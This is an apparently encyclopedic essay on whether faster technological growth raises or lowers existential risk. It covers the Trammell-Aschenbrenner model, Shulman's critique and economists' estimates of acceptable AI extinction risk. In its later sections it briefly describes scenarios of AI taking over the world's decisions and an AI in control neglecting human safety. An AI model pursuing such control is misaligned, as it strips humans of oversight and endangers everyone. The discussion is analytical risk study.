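The conclusion became more qualified with each revision. In an early 2024 abstract, Aschenbrenner and Trammell wrote that acceleration "typically decreases" the risk that a catastrophe ever occurs. By December 2024 they had limited the claim to acceleration that is neutral between sectors, and allowed for exceptions where policy fails badly or acceleration itself adds enough danger. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk up to that rate, so society has to accept more risk in exchange for more consumption only beyond it.

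They explain when the risk-minimizing growth rate is finite in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business essay. Faster growth reduces state risk by shortening the time spent at each level. It increases transition risk if the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation (ζ above 1), meaning that each additional experiment in a year adds more danger than the one before. The two effects can then balance at a finite growth rate, which is above zero if there is any state risk.

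A simple calculation shows how much the answer can vary. Leave out the planner, and suppose that state risk adds s to the hazard rate and transition risk adds k × (speed)², so that ζ is 2. The risk from each unit of new technology is then

s / speed + k × speed

The first term falls as development speeds up and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when the speed equals √(s/k), where state risk and transition risk contribute equally to the hazard rate.

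| Share of today's hazard rate that is state risk | Safest speed, compared with today's |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2 times |
| 50% | The same |
| 20% | Half |
| 1% | One tenth |

If ζ were 1 or less, faster technological progress would always be at least as safe, and there would be no finite optimal rate. With ζ at 2, the optimal rate could be above zero even if it meant slowing technology down by 90%. A positive optimal rate is therefore a weak result. It rules out permanent stagnation, but the case for going faster than today rests on the claim that the rate "may easily be high". That depends on how much of today's danger is state risk and how much is transition risk, which nobody has measured. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and economist, took the paper to show that faster growth can raise or reduce existential risk,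 depending on how it affects protection.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the distinction to AI development. In its reference scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Half of the cumulative risk is state risk, and the other half depends on how far AI capabilities advance, not how fast. If developers spent twice as long at each level of capability without improving protection, the state risk would double and the probability of catastrophe would rise to 87.5%. But safety researchers would also have twice as long to work before each new level. Gan treats the productivity of their research as the central unknown because it determines whether the extra time makes people safer.

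## Does the model support speeding up AI?

The first people to promote the model used it to defend economic growth in general. In *Securing posterity* (2020), an essay for the magazine Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner rejected the idea that people must choose between risky growth and safe stagnation. He listed AI that "could go rogue" as one of several dangers, along with climate change and engineered pathogens.

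Cowen greeted the 2019 draft with "Bravo!" on his blog, Marginal Revolution. The next year he quoted the essay there under the headline *Stagnation is the real risk*. In 2025 the blog carried the new paper's abstract with the comment "Self-recommending", but none of these posts argues for faster AI.

James Pethokoukis did make that argument in *AI acceleration* (2025), an issue of his newsletter *Faster, Please!* that presents speed as the solution to AI risk. He reasons that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to the danger, and the wealth created along the way pays for more safety. He concludes that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all", though he also mentions that Jones reached a more cautious view.

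The ten-step argument includes state risk but not transition risk. It also treats AI as if it were technology as a whole. 2PM draws a similarly unsupported conclusion when it uses the 2025 paper to argue against pauses in innovation, because the safest growth rate can be positive and still lower than today's.

### What the authors claim

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies only if every technology that affects the hazard rate speeds up in step. They accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research would. They also do not oppose regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They suggest that some critics of AI regulation, such as the investor Marc Andreessen in a 2023 manifesto, may think society should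 never give up much consumption for safety. They say their paper provides no reason to think so.

"Existential Risk and Growth" still leans toward faster progress. It concludes that people who care only about long-term survival should often welcome technological advances, and should support safety measures only when these are well targeted and do little to slow general progress.

One of their own examples shows how badly an uneven acceleration can turn out. Suppose that technology, A, makes the world more dangerous, while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable that better technology can't speed up:

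δ = A × (1 + t)^(−2), where A = (1 + t)^k

This simplifies to δ = (1 + t)^(k − 2), where t is time and k sets how fast the dangerous technology advances. When k is below 1, cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k).

| k | Cumulative risk | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1.5 | Infinite | 0 |

When k is 1.5, the hazard rate still falls every year, but too slowly for humanity to survive. People living in that world would see the risk falling and might conclude that acceleration was working.

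AI could produce this pattern if its capabilities improved quickly while the laws, treaties and research that safety depends on took as long as ever. It could also produce a more balanced acceleration, because AI may speed up research in every field, including safety. That would help only if AI were safe enough to use before its own dangers arrived. The model has no separate variable for AI, so it can't be used to judge which outcome is more likely.

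### Nobody is the planner

Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risks, objected that the original model treats existential risk policy as if the whole world made a single decision about how much consumption to give up for safety. He called this "assuming away approximately all of the problem". Buck quoted the objection in a November 2020 comment on Aschenbrenner's announcement post.

Shulman pointed out that a world run by the planner would have no nuclear arsenals and spend nothing on nuclear war. After the SARS outbreak, it would have paid for enough surveillance, protective equipment and research to stop COVID-19. It would spend vastly more than the real world on renewable energy research and AI safety. As AI became more dangerous, companies and countries would feel no pressure to take risks to stay ahead.

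Shulman gave several reasons why real decisions are different. Even the largest country contains only a small fraction of the world's people, so most of the benefit of its safety spending goes to foreigners. Politicians care more about their careers and terms of office than about how the country fares, and each voter or donor is a tiny share of the people affected. Countries also fear being conquered, which can lead them to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. Shulman thought people could have both very low existential risk and high consumption if they solved these problems and understood the risks well, but that getting richer wouldn't be the main way to become safer if the problems remained.

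There is good evidence that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies doing more, even without giving special weight to the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, but they consider this a large underestimate of the total effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and work aimed mainly at smaller disasters. In their numerical example, however, the best amount to spend today is zero. If Shulman and Thornley are right, the example is a poor guide to present policy, even if it is useful for thinking about the long run.

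A defender of the model could treat the planner as a rough guide, or as an upper limit on how much a world without altruism would spend on safety. Risk can still follow a Kuznets curve if richer societies spend more on safety, even if they always spend too little. In a related reply, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that slower technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner.

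We can test this reply on their 2024 example. Suppose that whoever decides on safety spending counts only a twentieth of its benefit, as one of 20 equal countries might. By my calculation, safety spending then starts about 110 years later than under the planner, and the long-run hazard rate is 11 times as high. The hazard rate still falls by 0.4% a year, so humanity can survive, but its chance of survival drops from 65% to roughly 2%. A ten-year leap in technology still reduces cumulative risk, but it raises the chance of survival by only about 0.02 percentage points. Getting the 20 countries to act as one would raise it by about 63 points.

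The kind of underspending that Shulman describes makes growth look like a minor concern next to cooperation, but it doesn't by itself make acceleration harmful. In the comments on the 2019 post, Benjamin Todd asked whether more investment in safety would do much more good than more growth, and Aschenbrenner replied that this "could definitely be the case". Trammell had already suggested that someone else compare growth with better international coordination.

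Arms races are a more serious threat to the result, because they can turn extra wealth into extra danger. Shulman's examples show that governments neglect safety and build terrible weapons, but not that safety spending fails to rise with income, or that arms races outweigh it when it does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't model elections, rival states or competing companies, so they have no estimate of how severe a policy failure would have to be to overturn the result. In their example of uneven acceleration, the result holds if safety improves at its old pace.

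### Is there time for the curve to turn?

In 2019, riceissa asked Aschenbrenner why his graphs covered hundreds of years when people worried about AI usually think about the next 20 to 100. Over the next century, the graphs show faster growth raising the risk of extinction. Holness-Tofts, commenting as Alex HT, partly agreed, saying that if AI arrives in the next 50 to 100 years and determines humanity's fate, the long-term benefits of a growth boom would never arrive. But he added that the length of the curve depends on the growth rate, and that very fast growth would probably come with early advanced AI. The whole curve might then take only decades.

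In the 2024 example, technology has to advance by about 65% from today's level before safety spending begins. This takes 25 years at 2% growth, but less than two years at 30%, a rate some economists consider possible with advanced AI. At 30% growth, the hazard rate would eventually halve about every 12 years, instead of every 170 years at 2%.

This answers the objection only if safety policy can change as quickly as technology. The model's planner adjusts policy at once, but a real government would have to pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate with rivals, all in under two years. Fast development may also add dangers of its own.

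riceissa mentioned two further reasons to prefer slower growth, both about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Wei Dai had argued that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and receives less effort, so delay gives safety a chance to catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that work on unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people and gains more from extra computing power. Holness-Tofts answered Wei Dai that the resources devoted to safety matter more than the time available, since a poor and reckless society may waste the extra years. To Yudkowsky's argument he had no answer, because the model doesn't go into that kind of detail. If either argument is right, faster growth speeds up danger more than safety.

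A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* worried that we might still be at the low-risk start of the curve, with a very high peak ahead when AGI arrives. They preferred to raise the share of resources spent on safety without changing growth. In the model, a distant peak is a good reason to lower the peak first, if the time before it can be used for that, but it is not a reason to slow down, because the world has to cross the peak eventually.

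### Weighing AI's benefits against extinction

Other economists have asked directly how much extinction risk is worth accepting for the benefits of AI. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones imagined that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. In this scenario, people would accept a 33% chance of extinction when γ is 1, but 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3 (summarised in slides, Jones 2025).

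The one large exception is that people would accept an extinction risk of about 25%, even with γ at 3, if AI also cured enough diseases to halve death rates. They would do so because they care about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or from AI. That reasoning fits people alive today, but a 25% chance of extinction would be far too high for anyone whose main concern is humanity's long-term survival.

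Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that takes over the world's main decisions. In their model, either the AI shares human goals and the economy grows far faster, or it doesn't and everyone dies immediately. The table shows the highest chance of extinction their planner would accept to raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, with a discount rate of 3%. The last column repeats their calculation but values a year of life at four years' consumption, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example.

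| γ | Growiec and Prettner | With a year of life worth four years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 11% |

Growiec and Prettner emphasise γ, and the figures in both columns fall as it rises. But their smallest figures also depend on an extremely high value of life. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. When γ is 1.5, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption. With a more ordinary value of life, the planner would still refuse many gambles on AI but would no longer require near-perfect safety.

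The case for spending more on AI safety is less fragile. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over the next decade and that spending could eliminate half of that risk. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP a year, even if people care nothing for future generations. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1%. It is zero in a third of them, usually because the risk is very small or very hard to reduce. A column in DT Next put actual spending at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified.

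These economists reach more cautious conclusions than Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly because they compare AI with an alternative free of extinction risk rather than with a world already in danger. Growiec and Prettner discuss other threats, including nuclear and biological weapons, but think unsafe AI is several orders of magnitude more dangerous.

The ten-year leap in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example lowers cumulative risk by about 0.01. If using AI to make that leap adds more than about a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe, the leap makes humanity less likely to survive overall.

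AI could also replace the people whose growing caution is supposed to lower the risk. In these models, wealth makes a society safer only if whoever is in charge values human survival. Growiec and Prettner apply Aschenbrenner's original hazard equation to a world that AI controls. If the AI's goals became fixed before it took account of the danger from rising consumption, it might produce no safety goods, and extinction would eventually be certain.

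### Pacing frontier AI

None of these papers assesses the 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI, the most capable systems, so applying their results to those proposals requires inference. Pacing would slow one technology while others continued, so a result about speeding up all technologies together doesn't count against it. A rule that delayed the next generation of AI by three months would add only about 0.025 percentage points of risk at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, even if it also held back every other technology and all safety progress for that time. The delay would improve the odds of survival if it reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than that, or by more than 0.25 percentage points if the hazard rate were 1% a year. An indefinite halt would be harder to justify unless safety work continued.
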